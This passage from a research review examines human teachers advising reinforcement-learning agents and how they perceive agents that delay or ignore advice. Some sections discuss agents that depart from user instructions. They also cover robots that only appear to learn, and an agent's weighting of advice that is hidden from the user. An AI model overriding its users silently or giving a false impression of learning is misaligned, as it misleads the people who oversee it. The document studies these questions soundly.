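The experiment is more informative about how much teachers differ. Late in training, 23 of the 79 agents cleared at most one line per game, while 47 cleared more than 100. Only two cleared between 5 and 20, so an average would describe very few of the teachers.

Showing teachers information about the agent is a gentler way to influence them. In the week-long Tetris experiment, Li, Hung and colleagues (2013), in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, added a bar chart above the game. It showed some people how many lines the agent had cleared in each game, and others the agent's uncertainty, measured by how far the current position was from the three most similar positions that had already received feedback. The table covers the 51 people who took part properly, and gives increases relative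 to those with no chart.

| Chart | People | Increase in feedback | Increase in training steps | Lines cleared per game after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | – | – | 927 |
| Performance | 16 | 165% | 565% | 1,242 |
| Uncertainty | 19 | 390% | 274% | 645 |

Both charts led people to give significantly more feedback. Agents trained with the performance chart performed better than those trained without a chart, and agents trained with the uncertainty chart, which drew the most feedback, performed worst. Neither group differed significantly from the agents trained without a chart (p = 0.27 and p = 0.24), so these differences could be due to chance.

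Li and colleagues explain the pattern with the saying "you get what you measure". People who saw the uncertainty chart could lower the bars by giving feedback in unfamiliar positions, whether or not the agent needed to know about them. They gave a lot of feedback on stacks of blocks that were high in the middle and low at the sides, which probably taught the agent little about playing well. People who saw the performance chart gave feedback on a narrower range of positions.

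This result matters for agents that ask for advice when they are uncertain. A simulated teacher answers every request in the same way and is not influenced by the bar chart. A person may start to treat low uncertainty as the goal, particularly if the agent measures how unfamiliar a situation is but not whether it matters. However, Li and colleagues' agents displayed their uncertainty without using it to decide when to ask, so the result is not direct evidence against asking.

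### People compared with computer advisers

People can match computer advisers if the interface makes up for their slow reactions. Burn, Crabbe and Hwa (2021), in *Let's Do the Time Warp Again*, built a version of Frogger that lets a teacher pause the game, rewind up to 50 states and control the frog for as long as they like. The agent learns from the teacher's moves through ordinary Q-learning.

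In a study by Burn and colleagues, 49 college students each taught an agent for up to ten minutes, with a budget of 5,000 actions. Each agent then continued training alone in 30 separate runs. The researchers compared these agents with agents taught by a trained computer player using three strategies for deciding when to give advice.

| Teacher | Average final reward |
|---|---|
| Computer, advises in important states | 44.80 |
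| Computer, corrects mistakes in important states | 42.46 |
| Computer, advises when agent and teacher both consider the state important | 41.78 |
| People | 40.96 |
| None | 26.38 |

The students' advice worked almost as well as the computer teachers' and far better than no advice. The students gave nearly all of it in the first 100 of about 5,000 episodes, while the computer teachers had to remain available throughout.

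But the students could play long stretches themselves, which is closer to demonstration than to action advice. When they pressed nothing, the frog stood still and the study counted this as advice, so some of the recorded advice was just hesitation. Rewinding also removed the delay that caused so many problems in mountain car. The result is good evidence that people know what to do in Frogger, but not that they could give that advice in time during live play.

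Burn and colleagues called a teacher "good" if their agent scored above average when the human training ended. After further training alone, the agents of "good" teachers scored lower on average (39.27) than those of "bad" teachers (42.22). Burn and colleagues suggest that the "bad" teachers encouraged more exploration. They report a p-value of 0.006, but this overstates the certainty if their test treated all 1,470 runs as independent, because the runs came from only 49 people.

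People can also help with less advice if they choose where to give it. In Dagenais and David's 2025 frozen lake test, an agent that gave advice its full weight reached the goal in 9,768 of 10,000 episodes after a person had rated a tenth of the squares. It reached the goal 9,900 times when a program rated every square. The human result is close to the best a human adviser could do, because the person already knew the whole map.

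### Where simulated teachers differ from people

Most simulated teachers make mistakes at random, give advice at a constant rate and don't respond to the agent. Liang and Cruz, for example, kept their adviser's availability fixed, though they acknowledge that people give advice more often in some tasks than in others. Studies of people mostly contradict these assumptions.

Repeated advice cancels out random mistakes. If a teacher is right 95% of the time and each mistake is independent, the chance that most of five recommendations for the same state are wrong is about 0.1%. But a person who gives advice late at a turning point will tend to be late there again, so repeated advice can be wrong in the same place, and these consistent errors mislead Policy Shaping.

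Teachers also misjudge right and wrong actions at different rates. If a teacher praises 90% of right actions and 45% of wrong ones, their praise doubles the odds that an action is right, while their criticism divides those odds by 5.5. Policy Shaping uses a single consistency value for both praise and criticism, so it would give this teacher's praise too much weight and their criticism too little.

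The assumption that people are always available to give advice is even less accurate. People give more advice in some situations than in others, often give more as the agent improves, and eventually leave. In Burn and colleagues' experiment, the advisers had left after about 2% of training. A simulated teacher that stays until training ends can keep replacing outdated advice and repeating useful advice. Tests with such a teacher therefore understate both the value of remembering good advice and the danger of being stuck with bad advice.

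The evidence on whether teachers react to the agent is more mixed. Knox and colleagues' students gave similar feedback whether or not they believed the agent was learning from it, and the agent's deliberate misbehaviour had no clear effect on how much feedback they gave. But people gave Sophie more rewards when they saw progress and stopped using signals that had no effect, and showing Li and colleagues' participants a bar chart changed how much feedback they gave. An agent that often ignores advice might therefore receive less of it, an effect that can't be observed with a simulated teacher whose availability is fixed.

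## Studies of how people perceive the agents they teach

Simulated teachers never get frustrated, so only trials with people can show whether a teacher will tolerate an agent that follows advice late, briefly or only some of the time. In 2018 Krening reported such a trial with 24 people, none of them experts in machine learning, including a piano teacher, a lawyer and a Marine veteran.

Each person trained two agents in Radiation World, the rescue game from the simulations. One agent used Newtonian Action Advice and the other used Policy Shaping. A randomly chosen half of the group trained the Newtonian agent first, and the rest trained it second. Both agents learned by Bayesian Q-learning, so they would have performed equally without a teacher.

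Participants taught the agents by voice, steering the Newtonian Action Advice agent with the words "up", "down", "left" and "right". With Policy Shaping, they praised or criticised the agent's past moves in their own words, and software trained on film reviews classified remarks such as "You're wasting time" as positive or negative. Participants stopped when the agent did what they wanted or when they no longer wanted to continue. They then rated the agent from 0 to 10 for frustration, performance, intelligence, immediacy (how quickly it responded) and transparency (how clear it was how the agent used their input).

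Newtonian Action Advice did significantly better on all five ratings. The p-values in the table come from Krening's 2019 conference paper. The last column, calculated from those p-values, is the average difference between a person's two ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences.

| Rating | p-value | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|
| Immediacy | 0.000002 | 1.3 |
| Transparency | 0.00001 | 1.1 |
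| Intelligence | 0.0001 | 0.9 |
| Frustration | 0.005 | 0.6 |
| Performance | 0.035 | 0.5 |

If the differences follow a normal distribution, about nine people in ten found the Newtonian Action Advice agent more immediate, but only about two in three thought it performed better. The performance result is also the least certain, because Krening ran nine tests and a p-value of 0.035 would not be significant after a strict correction for that many.

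The other four tests compared objective measures. People spent less time training the Newtonian Action Advice agent, and it earned more reward and finished episodes in fewer steps. The amount of input did not differ significantly (p = 0.26), which Krening takes to mean that both agents took equal effort to teach. But a non-significant difference among 24 people does not show that the amounts were equal, and the number of inputs does not measure the effort each one took.

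### What the trial cannot separate

When participants explained their frustration, they talked more about control than results, and they did not mention training time or reward. In *The Human Experience in Interactive Machine Learning*, Feigh and Krening quote one participant who felt "powerless to direct future actions" when giving critique, especially when trying to keep the agent out of the radioactive pit. Another did not understand how the agent would use critique.

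These comments are useful, but the trial cannot show which feature of Newtonian Action Advice people liked, because the two agents differed in the kind of input they took, whether that input carried over to the next few steps, and whether they always followed it.

The speech software may have mattered too. Recognising one of four words is easier than working out whether a free-form remark is positive, and a mistake by the sentiment software would have made the Policy Shaping agent look disobedient or confused.

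The design made the gap in immediacy almost inevitable, because people cannot use critique to tell an agent what to do next. The trial therefore supports a choice between the two complete systems, but it does not show that people would dislike an agent that weighs action advice against its own policy, or that they prefer advice to last several steps.

More recent trials have the same problem. In *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026), people trusted a responsive robot more than a control robot, by about 26 points on one 100-point scale and about 15 on another, although task accuracy did not differ significantly. According to the paper, adapting to the person may not explain the whole difference, because the responsive robot also gave people more and richer dialogue.

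### Changing one feature at a time

Krening and Feigh (2019), in *Effect of Interaction Design on the Human Experience with Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this by keeping action advice and changing how the agent responded to it. Another 24 people without machine learning experience each trained four versions of a Q-learning agent by voice, in balanced order. Feigh and Krening describe the versions as follows:

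- The five-step agent followed each instruction for five steps.
- The one-step agent followed it for one step.
- The probabilistic agent used chance to decide whether to follow the advice over five steps.
- The delayed agent waited two seconds and then followed the advice for five steps.

People often spent about four minutes and 2 to 10 episodes on each agent. They rated the five-step agent best overall and found it the least frustrating. They found the delayed agent the most frustrating and rated it worst for immediacy, transparency and intelligence.

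This is much better evidence than the first trial on the effects of delay and unreliable obedience. The delayed and probabilistic agents each differed from the five-step agent in one respect, so both traits seem to frustrate teachers even when the teachers give the same kind of advice. Krening's earlier claim that partial obedience frustrates people had weaker support, because the 2019 conference paper cites as evidence the comparison with Policy Shaping, in which obedience was only one of several differences.

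The five-step agent also earned more reward than the delayed and probabilistic agents, in less time and with less input. Feigh and Krening conclude that people perform worse with the versions they like least. This may be true without frustration being the cause, since a delayed agent is harder to steer however patient the teacher is. For example, a robot that makes two moves per second and keeps moving during a two-second delay turns four squares past where the teacher gave the advice, then goes the wrong way for five steps.

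### When teachers see only part of the world

In Radiation World the teacher sees the whole map and usually knows the best route. In *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction* (2021), Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues tested whether the findings hold when the teacher must also work out the route. People guided an agent through a Minecraft maze to find a character near the end. They had an angled view from above, which hid part of the maze, and a view from the agent's point of view.

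Twenty-four people taught agents in a maze without penalties, and 30 taught them in a maze with water, where entering the water meant failing the task and losing reward. All were novices and taught in person. Each trained four agents with the same names as before, but Srivastava and colleagues changed some details. People gave advice with arrow keys instead of speech, the probabilistic agent had a 60% chance of following advice, and the delayed agent stood still for two seconds before following advice for one step.

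The finding about reliability held in both mazes. People rated the probabilistic agent worse than the others, and it earned significantly less reward. An agent that follows each instruction with 60% probability looks very erratic to a teacher, because it will follow ten in a row only about 0.6% of the time, unless its own choices happen to match the advice.

The finding about delay did not hold. People rated the delayed agent about the same as the one-step and five-step agents, and in the maze with water they found it the least frustrating of the four. Srivastava and colleagues recommend adding a short delay when the teacher has limited information, suggesting that it gives the teacher time to decide what to do next.

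This recommendation goes further than the evidence, because the two studies used different kinds of delay. An agent that waits in place obeys the instruction in the square where the person gave it, and if it follows the instruction for only one step, a mistake does little harm. The delayed agent in the earlier study followed a late instruction for five steps. People may therefore have tolerated the new delay because it was less harmful, not because they could see less of the maze. Testing both kinds of delay in both settings would separate these explanations.

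Persistence had mixed results. People rated the five-step agent the most transparent in all three studies, including the 2019 one. But the one-step agent consistently earned the most reward. When people rated each agent separately, they rated the one-step agent the most intelligent in the maze without water, and it tied with the delayed agent in the maze with water. When they ranked all four agents at the end, they placed the five-step agent at or near the top in the settings with hazards and the one-step agent first in the maze without water.

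The five-step agent needed the least advice in the settings with hazards, but not in the maze without water. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that in that maze, people interrupted the agent partway through its five steps to change its direction. If so, the problem resembles the wall collisions in Krening's simulations, except that these teachers intervened.

Participants also explained their rankings in their own words. The table gives the percentage who mentioned each feature.

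| Feature | Frustration, no water | Frustration, water | Intelligence, no water | Intelligence, water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with advice | 67% | 50% | 67% | 47% |
| Speed of response | 33% | 47% | 38% | 30% |
| Randomness | 33% | 27% | 33% | 40% |
| Transparency | 33% | 23% | 43% | 7% |
| Needing less instruction | 29% | 13% | 24% | 27% |

Compliance came up most often in every column. The smaller differences mean little, since one person accounts for three to five percentage points.

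The p-values for the objective measures may also be too low. In the maze without water, they are consistent with an analysis that treated roughly 250 episodes as independent, although only 24 people took part. Episodes with the same teacher are not independent, so such an analysis overstates the certainty. The differences between the probabilistic agent and the others are probably large enough to remain significant after correcting for this, but small differences in reward or in the amount of advice may not be.

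In the maze without water, people gave less advice to agents they taught later in the session, which Srivastava and colleagues attribute to fatigue or loss of interest. But people kept advising the probabilistic agent no matter when they taught it. Over a short session, being ignored did not make people give less advice, though it made them more frustrated. Someone with a disobedient robot at home might still give up after a week, but a short session cannot show whether that happens.

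### Teachers judge what they can see

People can rate an agent as more intelligent even when it has not learned more. The Newtonian Action Advice agent seems intelligent partly because it immediately does what the person says, which requires no learning. Georgia Tech's *How Will People Teach Robots in the Future?*, a 2018 news article about the first trial, explains that people were drawn to action advice because they could see the agent adjust in real time, whereas critique had no such visible effect.

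An agent's visible responses can also mislead its teachers. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some of them, the robot learned nothing during the session, but scripted movements, gaze and other responses made it look as though it was learning. Teachers responded to these cues by exaggerating their movements or changing their timing, but this had no effect on what the robot did later.

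A designer who optimised only for the five ratings could end up with a similar agent, one that reacts instantly and learns nothing. The two main trials also measured reward, which partly guards against this. But reward earned during a session does not show what the agent learned, because an agent can earn it by following a competent person's instructions. Testing each agent alone afterwards would show how much it had retained.

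People also look at how an agent's behaviour changes over time. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 people videos of a cleaning robot and a robot arm at early, middle and late stages of training and asked how they would help. The 204 answers varied widely, but people seemed to consider whether a mistake was a pattern or a one-off and whether the robot was improving. Some said they would deliberately hold back to let the robot act alone.

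This is a problem for methods that make advice last, because the teacher may have stopped giving advice to see what the robot can do without it. If a long push or a stored instruction is still guiding the robot, the teacher can't find out. However, Hilpert and colleagues' participants only watched videos, so their answers show what people think they would do, not what they do when a robot is about to hit something.

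People can find an agent's unsteady behaviour unpleasant even when it has little to do with obedience. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025) asked people to rate agents they had trained, including in driving tasks, for compliance, performance and stress. It reports that its method was the most user-friendly and attributes this partly to a policy that always picks the same action in the same situation, which reduced jitter and sudden moves. People may therefore dislike probabilistic agents partly because they move erratically, and might prefer an agent that disagrees with its teacher consistently.

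### Satisfaction against protection from bad advice

In the human studies, people consistently dislike an agent that follows advice only some of the time. This seems to conflict with the mountain car simulations, where the car got stuck when it always obeyed stored advice but not when the advice faded.

The two sets of experiments tested different kinds of disobedience. The mountain car agent ignored only stored advice, at times when the teacher was silent. The probabilistic agents in the human studies could ignore an instruction the person had just given, which is more likely to annoy a teacher because the teacher is watching for a response.

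The human studies also gave disobedience little chance to be useful. Teachers in Radiation World usually knew the right route, so an agent that ignored them was mostly ignoring good advice. Even if the advice had been bad, random disobedience would have been a poor way to screen it, because it rejects good and bad instructions at the same rate. An agent that disobeyed only where its own experience was strong would reject more of the bad ones. The studies therefore show the harm from random disobedience but provide little evidence about disobedience with a good reason.

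A teacher would notice fading, however. If an agent reuses stored advice with a probability of 80% and its own choices don't match that advice, it follows the advice in all of ten advised states only about 11% of the time. A person watching the first few episodes would see it depart from their instructions in nearly every one. As the agent learns, its own choices increasingly match the good advice, so the remaining departures occur mainly where the advice was wrong or where the person wanted something the reward does not measure. A fixed schedule can start these departures before the agent has learned anything, which is a reason to base fading on the agent's confidence instead.

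Good results may not be enough to keep a teacher's trust. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), 30 people compared AI agents in written scenarios and activity logs. In 88.3% of comparisons where the work was equally good, they chose the agent that respected the user's wishes about when and how far to intervene. One participant saw no major harm in what an agent had done, but said "my trust declined because it handled things differently from what was requested". Others thought trust was hard to win back. The participants judged office-style assistants and did not teach anything, so the result supports Krening's concern only indirectly.

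Complete obedience can also hurt performance outside simulations. *XYEval* (2026) gave agents built on language models misleading suggestions from users, including on software tasks. Agents that failed had usually gone along with the suggestion early on. Those that succeeded had mostly resisted it at first, and either noticed the flaw immediately or collected evidence against it as they worked. More capable models may just be better at both resisting and solving the task, but it is hard to see how an agent could recover from a user's mistake without at some point departing from what the user said.

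### Telling teachers what happened to their advice

If part of the frustration comes from not knowing why an agent disobeys, an explanation might help. Verma, Kharkwal and Kambhampati (2022), in *Advice Conformance Verification by Reinforcement Learning agents for Human-in-the-Loop*, propose that agents report how much of a person's advice they use and which parts they reject. They point out that when an agent succeeds, its teacher may wrongly assume that it did so by following the advice.

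In their experiment, a simulated humanoid robot learned to walk, and the advice took the form of preferences between pictures of its posture. The report works like this:

1. The person chooses between two postures at a time in a knockout tournament, in which each preferred posture goes on to the next round.
2. A program turns the results into a tree, with the overall winner at the top.
3. The agent uses these preferences as an extra reward and learns how much weight to give them alongside the task's own reward.
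4. The program reruns the tournament with the same starting pairs, but the agent's combined reward now picks the winners. This produces a second tree to set beside the first.

Suppose the task reward is 5 for a bent posture and 4 for an upright one, and the person's preference subtracts 1 from bent and adds 1 to upright. If the agent gives the preference its full weight, upright scores higher, 5 to 4. If it learns a weight of 0.2, bent scores higher, 4.8 to 4.2, and the two trees will differ.

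Something similar happened when the person preferred a standing posture. The robot still learned to walk almost as well as possible, but its tree ranked bent postures above straight ones, contrary to the advice. Nobody could have seen this from its performance alone. When the advice matched the task reward exactly, the two trees were the same.

Verma and colleagues then showed the two conflicting trees to 20 people. All recognised that the trees expressed different preferences, and 17 agreed that the second tree favoured bent postures. This shows that people can read the trees, but the test was easy. The researchers told participants that the first tree favoured a straight posture and then asked whether they believed the second favoured a bent one, which invites a "yes". They also do not describe a comparison in which the trees matched, so the study does not show whether people can tell a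 faithful agent from an unfaithful one.

The study did not measure frustration or trust, or whether people gave better advice after seeing the trees. The advice was also about states ("standing is better than crouching") rather than actions. Advice about actions should be easier to report on, because an agent that stores instructions could list each one with how often it had followed or overridden it and the results of each choice. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) examines how people can tell whether their feedback improved an agent, and says researchers have studied this less than how agents learn from feedback.

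A report could make an agent more transparent, but participants in the first trial also complained of powerlessness. Learning that an agent has rejected an instruction might make people feel more powerless if they can do nothing about it. A report would be more useful if the person could answer it. For example, if the robot that was told to go around the rug reported that it was about to drop the instruction because the detour lost it 2 points, the person could identify the advice as a preference by replying that the detour was the purpose of the instruction.

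But each such exchange takes the teacher's time. Dallas and colleagues found that robots with more visible learning processes helped teachers better understand what was going on, but often gave them more work, such as answering questions and labelling data. A robot that asked about every rejected instruction would lose much of the benefit of remembering advice, so it would need to ask only when the answer could change what it does.
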